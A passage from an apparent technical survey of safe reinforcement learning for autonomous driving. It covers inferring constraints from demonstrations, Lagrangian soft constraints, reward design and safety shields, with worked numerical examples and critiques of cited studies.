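All the methods with explicit rules assume that someone can write the rules down, but some rules are hard to specify. For example, drivers adjust their speed and their distance from other cars to the traffic, the weather and local custom (Liu, Luo et al., 2022, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Inverse constraint learning tries to recover such rules from demonstrations.

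The basic idea comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is known and that a driver chooses a path $\xi$ with a probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward for that path. A constraint set $C$ rules some paths out, which makes the remaining ones more probable. If none of the $N$ demonstrations violates $C$, their likelihood is

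$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi)}$$

If even one demonstration violates $C$, the likelihood is zero. The best constraint therefore rules out as many high-reward paths as possible without ruling out any that a driver took.

Suppose there is a queue at a motorway exit. Drivers can overtake it on the hard shoulder, wait in their lane, or carry on to the next exit and drive back. Under a reward that depends mostly on time, the probabilities of these choices are 80, 19 and 1 per cent respectively. Ten recorded drivers all wait.

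| Inferred rule | Likelihood of the ten demonstrations |
|---|---|
| None | $0.19^{10} \approx 0.00000006$ |
| No detour | $(0.19/0.99)^{10} \approx 0.00000007$ |
| No driving on the shoulder | $(0.19/0.20)^{10} \approx 0.60$ |
| Neither shoulder nor detour | $1$ |

Banning the shoulder makes the recordings about ten million times as likely, which is strong evidence for the rule. But the likelihood is highest when the detour is banned too, even though drivers are allowed to take it and just had no reason to. Banning an action that nobody took can never lower the likelihood, so by this measure the best set of rules bans everything that isn't in the recordings.

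The usual remedy is to prefer small sets of constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a greedy search that starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises the likelihood most. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version that also penalises the size of the set. In the example, subtracting one from the natural logarithm of the likelihood for each constraint keeps the ban on the shoulder and drops the ban on the detour. But if 100 drivers all waited, the same penalty would keep both bans. With only the shoulder forbidden, the model predicts that five drivers in 100 will take the detour, so the fact that none did counts as evidence that the detour is forbidden too. Drivers may simply dislike detours more than the assumed reward implies.

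Many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour, so we can't tell from recordings alone whether drivers avoided something because it was forbidden or because it was unattractive. This is called the identifiability problem. Scobee and Sastry partly got around it in an experiment with people walking through a room. They learned the reward from recordings made when the room was empty, then inferred the constraint from recordings made with an obstacle in place. A similar method might work for a road before and after a rule changes, but most driving data doesn't include such a comparison.

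Real recordings also contain violations. If one of the ten drivers had used the shoulder, the method could not have inferred the ban. It also can't infer a speed limit below the speed of the fastest driver in the data. More recent methods learn how permissible each action is on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of only whether it is allowed. Liu and colleagues also estimate a probability distribution over that value to show how uncertain the inference is.

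Inferred constraints are also hard to check, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow. Liu and colleagues therefore used artificial experts in their benchmark instead of human demonstrations. They built highway scenes from recorded traffic, trained the experts under known limits on speed and distance, and tested whether each algorithm could recover those limits.

*DRIVE* learns from drone recordings of human drivers at an urban junction. It scores each change of state from one moment to the next with a function $\phi \ge 0$, where a low score means the change looks like human driving. A planner then searches for paths that keep $\phi$ below a threshold and stay within fixed limits on speed, acceleration and distance. The table shows how often the resulting paths broke each kind of constraint.

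| Recording | Learned constraint | Speed or motion limits | Collision constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction used for training | 0.00% | 3.92% | 1.18% |
| Second junction recording | 0.08% | 5.84% | 3.31% |
| Motorway | 0.00% | 3.62% | 4.58% |
| Roundabout | 0.00% | 3.34% | 4.70% |

*DRIVE* emphasises its near-perfect results for the learned constraint, but it measures them with the same function $\phi$ that the planner had to satisfy. The results show that the planner satisfied $\phi$, but they don't show whether $\phi$ captures what human drivers avoid. A constraint that permitted almost everything would get the same score. $\phi$ may be too permissive, because the paper's training formula treats the normalising term, the counterpart of $Z(C)$, as a constant. In the motorway example, $Z(C)$ is the only part of the likelihood that rewards ruling out paths nobody took. Without it, a $\phi$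 of zero everywhere would fit the recordings perfectly.

*DRIVE* describes its speed and distance limits as hard constraints, but its planned paths sometimes broke them. The planner may have broken the distance limit partly because it relies on convex optimisation, and the region outside a circle around another car isn't convex.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a newer method that infers constraints without recordings of unsafe behaviour. The algorithm first learns the system's dynamics from the demonstrations, then looks for small changes to each demonstration that would have earned more reward. If an optimal expert didn't make such a change, something must have prevented it, so the algorithm treats the improved version as a violation. For example, a driver who holds exactly 100 km/h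 on an empty road provides evidence of a limit at 100. The method depends on locally optimal demonstrations and, in its main form, a known reward. If the driver held 100 km/h to save fuel and the reward omits fuel, the inferred limit is false. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots rather than cars.

### Constraints outside the training states

Imitation training enforces a constraint only in the situations used in training, whether the constraint comes from an engineer or from demonstrations. The theorem by Cao and Borrelli covers $N$ training states, but a car needs a safe action in every state it visits. Their racing policy imitated an expert whose actions had all passed the safety filter, yet it still had violations in 7 per cent of episodes. In the experiment by Andrews and colleagues, training applied the pedestrian constraint only at recorded moments when a pedestrian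 was visible. For any other position or speed, the policy's braking depends on how well the network generalises.

The results of *DRIVE* suggest that the gap widens as conditions change. Although the planner received the collision constraint explicitly each time, violations rose from about 1 per cent on the junction it trained on to 3 per cent on a second junction recording and nearly 5 per cent on the motorway and the roundabout.

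Testing on new states can estimate the remaining risk but can't rule it out. If a policy takes a safe action in all of 100,000 independently chosen new states, its true error rate is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence. At ten decisions per second, that could still mean one unsafe action every 56 minutes. Success on the training states is weaker evidence, because the network was trained to fit those states. DAgger helps by collecting states that the policy itself reaches, but it can't collect them all. Cao and Borrelli therefore consider it sensible to run a safety filter as a fallback while the car drives, even for a policy trained with their method.

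## Soft constraints in reinforcement learning

Because an RL policy trains on its own driving, a soft constraint can apply in any situation the policy encounters, not only in recorded ones. The designer can either set a fixed penalty for violations in the reward, or set a limit on violations and learn the penalty during training.

### A reward that multiplies its scores

Xiaomi's *DriveZero*, released in September 2026, shows how far a fixed reward can go. At each step, its RL teacher receives

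$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the penalty for colliding or leaving the road, $d_t$ is 1 if either has just ended the drive and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is the one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ run from 0 to 1 and cover lane crossing, position in the lane, the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A training drive has 110 steps.

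If five scores are 1 and the time-to-collision score is 0.1, the average of the six is 0.85, but their product is 0.1. However, the product treats all criteria as equally important, so a comfort score of 0.1 lowers it as much as a time-to-collision score of 0.1.

*DriveZero* ends the drive after a crash, so the car loses all future reward in addition to receiving the explicit collision penalty of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, perfect driving would have earned up to $(1/110)/(1-0.99) \approx 0.91$, so losing it nearly doubles the penalty. A car that is already driving badly loses less by crashing. If its scores multiply to 0.2, it loses only 0.18 in future reward.

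The teacher is a small network with 5.7 million parameters, trained from random weights. Recordings supplied 922,703 starting scenes and their goals, but no actions to copy. Half of the training scenes used replayed traffic and half used cars that react to the policy. Because drivers rarely brake hard in the recordings, the simulator sometimes made a vehicle ahead stop suddenly, decelerating at up to 10 m/s². Training ran 196,608 scenes in parallel on 96 processors for about 21 hours, for a total of roughly 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving.

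### What the score rewards

The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, comfort, and compliance with speed limits and driving direction. Averaged over three test sets, each with replayed and reactive traffic, the teacher scored 93.01. The recorded human driving averaged about 83, but that figure is unfair to the humans, because a recorded path can't adapt to cars that no longer follow the recording. The fairer comparison uses replayed traffic only:

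| Test set, replayed traffic | Recorded human driving | Teacher | Teacher with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 95.16 | 95.54 |
| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 89.97 | 91.13 |
| Test14-random | 94.03 | 94.50 | 95.93 |

The last column shows the results of adding a search while the car drives, which raised the overall average to 93.57. The policy proposes its preferred action and 63 alternatives. A five-step simulation then scores each action by the training reward plus the critic's estimate of what follows. The car switches to an alternative only if it scores at least 0.03 higher, about the reward for three steps of perfect driving. Since the search uses the training reward, it can't correct anything the reward leaves out.

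Neither the teacher's reward nor the nuPlan score accounts for red lights. In a smaller side experiment, Xiaomi's researchers added a red-light term to the reward. Among scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the light, the share with a violation fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so a developer tuning the reward to raise those scores would have removed the term.

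The full *DriveZero* system uses only cameras and learns from the teacher's paths. Its best version scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, against 94.8 for the human drivers, but this doesn't show that it drives more safely than people. The humans did better on every safety component, scoring 100 each for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and time to collision, while the system scored 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3. The system's total was higher because it made more progress, scoring 92.5 against 87.5.

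Xiaomi has also run a version of the teacher on a small fleet in real traffic. The technical report describes a demonstration on a crowded urban road but does not give collision or takeover rates.

### From a fixed price to a limit

Adding the expected-cost limit described earlier to a Markov decision process makes it a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Let $J_R(\theta)$ be the policy's expected total reward, $J_C(\theta)$ its expected total cost, and $b$ the budget. The Lagrangian combines them:

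$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The constrained problem can be treated as a game against an opponent who chooses the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to minimize the Lagrangian. If the policy exceeds its budget, the opponent can push the Lagrangian towards minus infinity by raising $\lambda$ indefinitely. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_R$. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one that earns the most reward while staying within budget.

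Training plays both sides in turn. While $\lambda$ stays fixed, so does $\lambda b$, and the policy simply maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$. This is an ordinary penalised reward. One critic usually estimates future reward and a second estimates future cost, so that the algorithm can weigh the two for each action. Then the policy stays fixed and $\lambda$ takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}$. The slope of $\mathcal{L}$ in $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - b)$, which gives the update

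$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b)\big)$$

As an invented example, suppose the cost is the number of seconds per drive that the car spends too close to another vehicle. The limit is 2 seconds, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and $\lambda$ starts at zero.

| Update | Average cost | Cost minus limit | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 7 | +5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | 1.4 |
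| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1.3 |

After the first update, each second of close following reduces the policy's reward by 0.8 units. At the third update, the cost is still slightly above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises again. By the fourth, the car is more cautious than it needs to be, but $\lambda$ has only begun to fall, and it will keep falling until the car follows too closely again.

### Why violations continue during training

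The multiplier is a running total of past violations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that this makes it an integral controller, a type known to react late and overshoot. It can't respond to a violation until the batch of drives containing it ends. Violations continue even after training settles. If the limit keeps the policy from earning more reward, the best policy has an average cost of exactly $b$, so roughly half of the batches will exceed it by chance.

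Two refinements borrow more from control engineering. A PID multiplier adds a term for the present violation and another for how quickly it is changing. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) starts with a loose limit near the policy's current cost and tightens it smoothly. It also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from noise and policy changes, and corrects for it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared both refinements with the original method on simulated tasks with car-like robots, using the same RL algorithm each time. The table shows the share of training during which the cost exceeded its limit.

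| Multiplier update | CarPush task | RacecarGoal task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68% | 81% |
| PID | 62% | 72% |
| ADRC | 42% | 47% |

These averages vary by 11 to 25 percentage points between training runs, so the small gain from PID may be chance. In a separate test on the second task, the full ADRC method was over the limit 33 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent without gradual tightening, so starting with a loose limit can reduce violations of the final one. But even the best of these methods would be unacceptable for training a car on a public road.

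*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why better cost estimates don't stop the swings. For a fixed policy with average cost $c$ and budget $b$, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on $\lambda$ is $\lambda(b-c)$. This is linear in $\lambda$, so it is lowest at zero if the policy is within budget and at the largest allowed value if it isn't. Small update steps slow the switching between these extremes but don't remove its cause. In the earlier junction example, the policy drives like A when $\lambda$ is below about 40,400 and like B when it is above, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it settle between the two.

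One remedy is to add $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lambda^2$, which turns the straight line into a curve with its lowest point at

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{c-b}{\eta}\Big)$$

The multiplier now changes smoothly, but it is positive only while the policy exceeds the limit. If the car needs a multiplier of 1.2 to keep its distance and $\eta$ is 0.5, the cost settles 0.6 seconds above the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes a smoother rule that also accounts for the variability of costs, and bounds how far the result can miss the limit. The proof covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

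### One multiplier or many

A single multiplier has the weakness of averages described earlier. If a tenth of the car's drives include a blind junction, and it spends five seconds too close to others in each of those drives but none in the rest, the average is half a second per drive. That is well under the limit of 2 seconds, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the car remains unsafe at blind junctions.

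A state-dependent multiplier gives each situation its own price:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\,(J_C(s) - b)\big]$$

$J_C(s)$ is the expected cost from state $s$ onwards. Now $\lambda(s)$ rises at the blind junctions and stays at zero on the open road. A car meets too many states to list a multiplier for each, so *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses a neural network to produce them. But in a state from which no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda(s)$ grows without bound. Because one network produces all the multipliers, this growth may also raise them in similar but harmless states.

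A multiplier that varies with state and action may not be worth the added complexity. In theory, the method in *EigenSafe* (2025), which estimates how safe a learned controller is, requires one. *EigenSafe* uses a single number instead, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints. But a large uniform multiplier can also make a policy overly cautious where there is no danger.

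A compromise is to use one multiplier for each kind of violation. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses one for a racing car's rate of turn and another for its sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. If the car slides too much but doesn't turn too fast, only the sideslip multiplier increases.

None of these multipliers accounts for how bad the worst drives are. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead train a policy for junctions without traffic lights on the average of its worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Suppose one action earns 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 50 the tenth time, while a cautious action always earns 3. The risky action has the higher overall average, 4 points, but over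 the worst fifth of outcomes it averages −20, while the cautious one still earns 3. This is also a soft constraint, and Li, Yu and colleagues add a safety filter because the policy comes with no guarantee.

### Traffic rules as costs

Many traffic rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a car may cross a stop line only if it has already stopped, which can't be determined from its current position and speed. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. These include G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until", so "never collide" is written as G ¬collision.

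Software turns each rule into an automaton, a small state machine that changes state when something relevant happens during the drive, for example from "must stop" to "has stopped". When the car breaks the rule, the automaton outputs a cost, which is higher for more serious rules. A rule such as "eventually reach the goal" can't be broken at any particular moment, so its automaton outputs a cost at every step until the car arrives. The policy also receives the automaton's state as input, which indicates what the car still has to do. Each rule has its own multiplier.

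A formally stated rule can still fail to capture the intended behavior. One of the paper's examples requires that entering an intersection is *eventually* followed by a green light. A car that runs a red light satisfies this rule as soon as the light turns green. The Tartu policy that steered around the stop line exploited the same kind of mistake.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the method in CARLA with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. They trained three policies per method for only 100,000 steps each. The shielded baseline blocks actions classified as unsafe, and TIRL-PPO is an existing safe-RL method.

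| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Average speed | Steps per drive | Collisions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 | 1% | 0.45 | 4,030 | 8 |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 | 8% | 0.07 | 9,460 | 7 |
| PPO with shield | 0.267 | 7% | 10.63 | 93 | 164 |
| PPO with one multiplier | 0.233 | 8% | 0.96 | 6,616 | 103 |
| LTL, strict limit | 0.143 | 8% | 3.57 | 703 | 154 |
| LTL, relaxed limit | 0.170 | 24% | 1.48 | 4,859 | 10 |

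The baselines are weak. TIRL-PPO barely moved, and the shielded policy crashed almost immediately. Even the best policy completed less than a quarter of its route, which is unsurprising after so little training. CARLA's first RL policy trained for a hundred times as many steps and still did poorly.

The strict version has the lowest collision rate, but its three training runs differed so much that its range overlaps with plain PPO's. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the shielded policy reckless, partly because it had 164 collisions, but their strict version had 154 by the same count.

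It's also unclear whether the temporal rules helped. A variant that penalised only collisions, with a loose limit, completed 27 per cent of the route on average with a collision rate of 0.193, though its runs varied enormously. Changing the limit had no consistent effect. Limits of 0.02 and 0.1 gave the two LTL results in the table, but a limit of 0.05 gave a collision rate of 0.273, worse than plain PPO. By the end of training, the multipliers in the two main versions had shrunk to 0.03 and almost zero, so the rules carried little weight in the objective.

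The paper includes a theorem that training approaches a stationary point, where further small updates bring little improvement. The theorem doesn't show that the policy at that point obeys the rules.

### Over budget on the racetrack

The FormulaOne tests are a harder problem for constrained methods. They use a simulated race car on a walled track from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of safe-RL tasks. Each step in which the car touches a barrier adds 1 to its cost. The budget is 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows contact in 2.5% of steps. The easiest level has no barriers on the road, while the two harder ones have many.

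*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) reports that constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update to policies it predicts will stay within the limit, and that it uses no multiplier.

| Method | Cost, middle level | Cost, hardest level | Return, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 217 | 269 | 1.3 |
| CPO | 36 | 36 | 0.3 |
| PPO with multiplier | 68 | 56 | 0.7 |
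| PPO with PID multiplier | not tested | 23 | 0.2 |

The constraints removed most of the contact, but both standard methods still exceeded the limit. The PID version met the limit on average, but its return was close to zero.

Tetteh and Fleming argued that these methods react too late, because the cost stays at zero until the car hits something. They added CLIP, a ready-made model that rates how well an image matches a text such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Good scores earned a bonus in the reward. Danger scores went into the multiplier update, averaged over all the driving since the previous one:

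$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta_1(J_C - b) + \eta_2(\bar{c} - \tau)$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average danger score and $\tau$ is a threshold. In one example drive, the danger score rose several steps before the collision cost did. On the hardest level, the full method averaged a cost of 22.5 and a return of 31.8. The June paper concluded that the signal lets the policy anticipate collisions.

In September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested their earlier claim properly in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* and withdrew most of it. They recorded 180 drives from each of two policies and checked whether any CLIP score was higher when a collision lay 1 to 40 steps ahead. On their measure, chance is 0.5 and a useful warning would be above that. All 96 results lay between 0.15 and 0.50, so the CLIP scores tended to be lower before a collision.

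The danger term could hardly have worked in any case. With the weights used, it tightened the budget of 25 by about 0.001 and never changed the direction in which $\lambda$ moved in 8,572 updates. A perfect collision detector would have had the same problem, because averaging over thousands of steps removes the information about when the danger occurred.

The high return was also misleading, because almost all of the 31.8 points came from the CLIP bonus. Without it, the policies earned 0.06. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed even the first of the track's seven stages. Average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance driven, with a correlation of 0.98, so the "safer" policies had mostly driven less. This correlation depends heavily on two methods that drove much further than the rest. Still, a policy can easily meet a limit on cost per episode by hardly moving, so a cost figure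 means little without a measure of progress.

The two papers also disagree about MetaDrive, a simulator with ordinary traffic. The measure is the share of drives that exceeded four times the budget. In June, the method reduced this share from 41 to 26 per cent at medium difficulty but did not help on the easy and hard settings. In September, it helped only on the hard setting, where the share fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent, while on the easy setting the share rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent.

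Chance variation between training runs explains part of the disagreement. When Tetteh and Fleming trained the same configuration twice, the results differed by 7 to 8 percentage points, and by 11.5 on the hard runs that the two sets had in common. The improvement on the hard setting is hardly larger than this difference. It may also reflect passivity, because 29 per cent of the new policy's drives in that setting had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5 per cent before.

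### When a tuned penalty does as well

If the multiplier settles at some value $\lambda^*$, the final policy has the same objective as it would with a penalty fixed at $\lambda^*$ from the start. Setting a limit therefore automates the choice of penalty, but it doesn't make the policy safer than the right fixed penalty would. A fixed penalty also has the advantage of not oscillating.

A tuned penalty should therefore do as well as a multiplier when the task, the traffic and the rest of the reward stay the same, and when the designer can do several training runs to find the right value. *DriveZero* trains in under a day, and its fixed penalties produced the strongest nuPlan results described here, though not in a controlled comparison. Neither the temporal-logic study nor the FormulaOne papers tested a multiplier against an equally carefully tuned fixed penalty.

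A limit still applies when the designer changes the reward. If the reward for progress doubles, a fixed collision penalty has half as much relative weight, while a multiplier rises until the policy meets the limit again. The multiplier can also start at zero and grow, which is the schedule Knox and colleagues recommend for cars that would otherwise learn to stay parked. But the limit, the update step and the starting value all need tuning.

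Red-light violations are a good candidate for a limit. With *DriveZero*'s added reward term, they still occurred in 2.03 per cent of scenes, and a fixed reward doesn't define an acceptable rate. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the multiplier would keep increasing the penalty until the policy met the limit or proved unable to. Violations at that rate are common enough to measure in every batch.

Collisions at human rates are too rare to guide the Lagrange multiplier from one update to the next. One *DriveZero* update uses about 1,200 hours of simulated driving, or 36,000 km at an average of 30 km/h. A policy as safe as American drivers, who average 829,000 km per reported crash, would crash about once every 23 updates. The multiplier would drift down during the updates without a crash and jump when one occurred, by which time the policy would have changed. Designers can instead limit a more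 frequent event, such as a short time to collision, but they still have to show how these near misses relate to crashes.

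## Hard constraints in reinforcement learning

A Lagrange multiplier responds to violations after they have happened. Enforcing a hard constraint requires a program, called a shield, that checks each action before the car carries it out, both during and after training. A shield requires a model of how the car and the traffic around it can move, but not an estimate of how often collisions occur.

### Verified actions

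A shield has to look beyond the next state, because a car can be in a safe state and still be certain to crash. Krasowski and colleagues therefore build their guarantee on verified actions. An action is verified only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers another verified action. If $R(s,a)$ is the set of all states the car could be in after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varphi(s,a) = 1$ means that the action is verified, then

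$$\varphi(s,a) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every } s' \in R(s,a) \text{ is in } S_{\text{safe}} \text{ and has some } a' \text{ with } \varphi(s',a') = 1$$

The guarantee follows by induction. If the car starts in a safe state and takes a verified action, then whatever happens next, the new state is also safe and has a verified action. The same is true at every later step, so the car never leaves the safe states.

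This definition is recursive, so the engineer needs a way to end the recursion. One way is to compute in advance a set of safe states that the car can always remain in, and then check only that each action keeps the car in that set. Another is to follow the proposed action with a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill, and check the whole sequence. The recursion ends at the standstill if a stationary car counts as safe. Control engineers use the term recursive feasibility to mean that an allowed action always remains available. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) applies this idea to groups of vehicles that learn together.

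The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The drive starts in a state that has a verified action.
- The model covers everything the real car and other road users can do that affects safety.
- The sensors measure the state to within a known error.
- The shield finishes its calculation before the car has to act.

Because the model is conservative, a shield may reject safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one while the assumptions hold.

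### One car-following decision, three shields

Suppose a car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 20 m/s, 15 metres apart. The car can brake at 6 m/s², and the model assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The policy chooses a new acceleration every half second. A state is safe if the car could still stop in time when both vehicles brake as hard as they can:

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 \times 8}$$

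Here $d$ is the gap, $v$ is the car's speed and $v_f$ is the speed of the vehicle ahead. This is the RSS distance with the response time set to zero. The car currently needs 8.3 metres and has 15, so it has 6.7 metres to spare.

The policy now proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle ahead brakes fully for the next half second. That vehicle slows to 16 m/s, the car reaches 20.5 m/s, and the gap shrinks to 13.9 metres. The car would then need a gap of 19 metres, so the shield rejects the action. By the same calculation, the car has to brake at about 1.9 m/s² or harder.

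A shield can enforce this in three ways.

**Replacement** substitutes a verified action for the rejected one. The simplest substitute is the fallback manoeuvre, here braking at 6 m/s². The shield can also pick a verified action at random, in this case anything from −6 to −1.9 m/s².

**Projection** finds the verified action closest to the proposal:

$$\min_{\tilde a}\ (\tilde a - a)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\tilde a) = 1$$

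The answer is to brake at 1.9 m/s².

**Masking** removes unverified actions before the policy selects one. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 50% to accelerating at 2 m/s², 30% to holding speed, 10% to braking at 2 m/s², and 5% each to braking at 4 and 6 m/s². If only the three braking actions are verified, the mask removes the other two and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The policy then brakes at 2 m/s² with a probability of 50%, and at 4 or 6 m/s² with a probability of 25% each.

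| Method | Acceleration | Spare distance half a second later, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | −6 m/s² | 6.7 m |
| Projection | −1.9 m/s² | 0 m |
| Masking, most likely choice | −2 m/s² | 0.2 m |

Projection changes the policy's choice the least, but it uses up the whole margin. If the vehicle ahead then brakes fully, the car must brake at 6 m/s² from the next step on. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row left the shield with very few verified actions. Full braking keeps the margin, but it is uncomfortable and may stop the policy from completing its task.

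Masking is easy when the policy chooses from a short list of actions, because the shield can check each one. When steering and acceleration are continuous, the shield has to compute the whole set of verified actions, which can have a complicated shape. Krasowski and colleagues know of no efficient general method for this.

### Control barrier functions

The spare distance in this example is a simple control barrier function. Such a function, $h$, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. (This is the opposite sign to the earlier formula for limits at every step.) The shield accepts an action only if $h$ doesn't fall too quickly:

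$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\beta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the car may use at most half of its spare distance in each step. It has 6.7 metres now, so it must brake at 3.9 m/s² or harder to keep at least 3.3 metres in the worst case. With $\beta = 1$, it only has to keep $h$ from becoming negative, and braking at 1.9 m/s² is enough. A smaller $\beta$ makes the car respond while it still has plenty of room. If the condition holds at every step, $h$ can approach zero but never fall below it.

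*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives the continuous-time version, in which $h$ may fall no faster than $\alpha h$ per second. Over a short step of length $\Delta t$, this is approximately the condition above with $\beta = \alpha\,\Delta t$. If the control input affects the motion linearly, finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic programme, which computers can solve quickly.

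A suitable $h$ is hard to find. The gap minus two metres, for example, doesn't work. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 15 metres ahead. After half a second of full braking the gap is 5.75 metres, so $h$ is 3.75 and the condition with $\beta = 1$ holds. But the car is still moving at 17 m/s and will hit the lorry during the next step. A valid barrier function must account for speed and braking power. The spare distance does, and full braking always keeps it from shrinking as long as the vehicle ahead behaves as assumed. Krasowski and colleagues note that barrier functions are especially hard to find when obstacles move.

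A barrier function can also leave a car safe but stuck. If the policy heads straight for a goal behind a parked lorry, the shield may keep cancelling the forward motion without steering the car around the lorry. Chen and colleagues optimised the controller and the shield together. In simulations of obstacle avoidance, this removed some of the points where the system got stuck, but they used simple linear systems rather than cars.

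### Reachable sets of other traffic

In the car-following example, a single worst case was enough. At a junction or during a lane change, the shield has to account for everything several vehicles might do. Set-based prediction does this by computing each vehicle's reachable set.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Its possible positions span 5.5 metres of road after one second, 22 metres after two seconds and 79 metres after four seconds, plus the length of the vehicle in each case. If it can also change lanes, the possible positions spread sideways. Over a long prediction, they can therefore cover the road ahead even when traffic is light.

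Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, combined these predictions with the reachable set of the car itself. Their shield works in three steps:

1. It computes all the states the car could reach with any permitted control input, and keeps track of which input leads where.
2. It rules out the inputs that could take the car into space that another road user might occupy.
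3. If the policy's choice is among those, it selects the closest remaining input.

They tested a policy in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of motion-planning problems. It collided in ten of them without the shield and in none with it. The share of scenarios in which the car reached its goal also rose slightly, from 95.35 to 96.25 per cent. Solving the projection problem took 0.043 seconds on average. Although ten collisions is a small number, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because both tests used the same scenarios.

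However, the shield looked only 0.8 seconds ahead, while a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 3.3 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. The shield therefore didn't ensure that another safe action would be available at the end of each plan, which the induction requires. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe stop.

They also ran the shield on a real model car, 51 centimetres long and limited to half a metre per second. The policy drove into an obstacle without the shield and avoided it with the shield. The researchers recorded the car's movements and set the error bounds wide enough to cover everything in the recordings, so the proof holds only if the car never behaves worse than it did there.

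### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

In a 2023 benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two standard control problems: balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained policies with five RL configurations, using ten random seeds for each.

All three shields kept the system safe throughout, as expected from the theory. The unshielded policies still violated the constraints after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward and intervened much less than projection. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution.

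The ranking may not hold for driving, because neither task had traffic and the researchers could compute the full safe set in advance. Random replacement is also less attractive in a car, where it could replace a slightly unsafe proposed action with an emergency stop.

The benchmark also compared ways for the policy to learn from an intervention. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened gave the best results for both replacement and projection. With this penalty, the shielded policies received more reward than the average unshielded policy.

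### Learning when the shield changes the action

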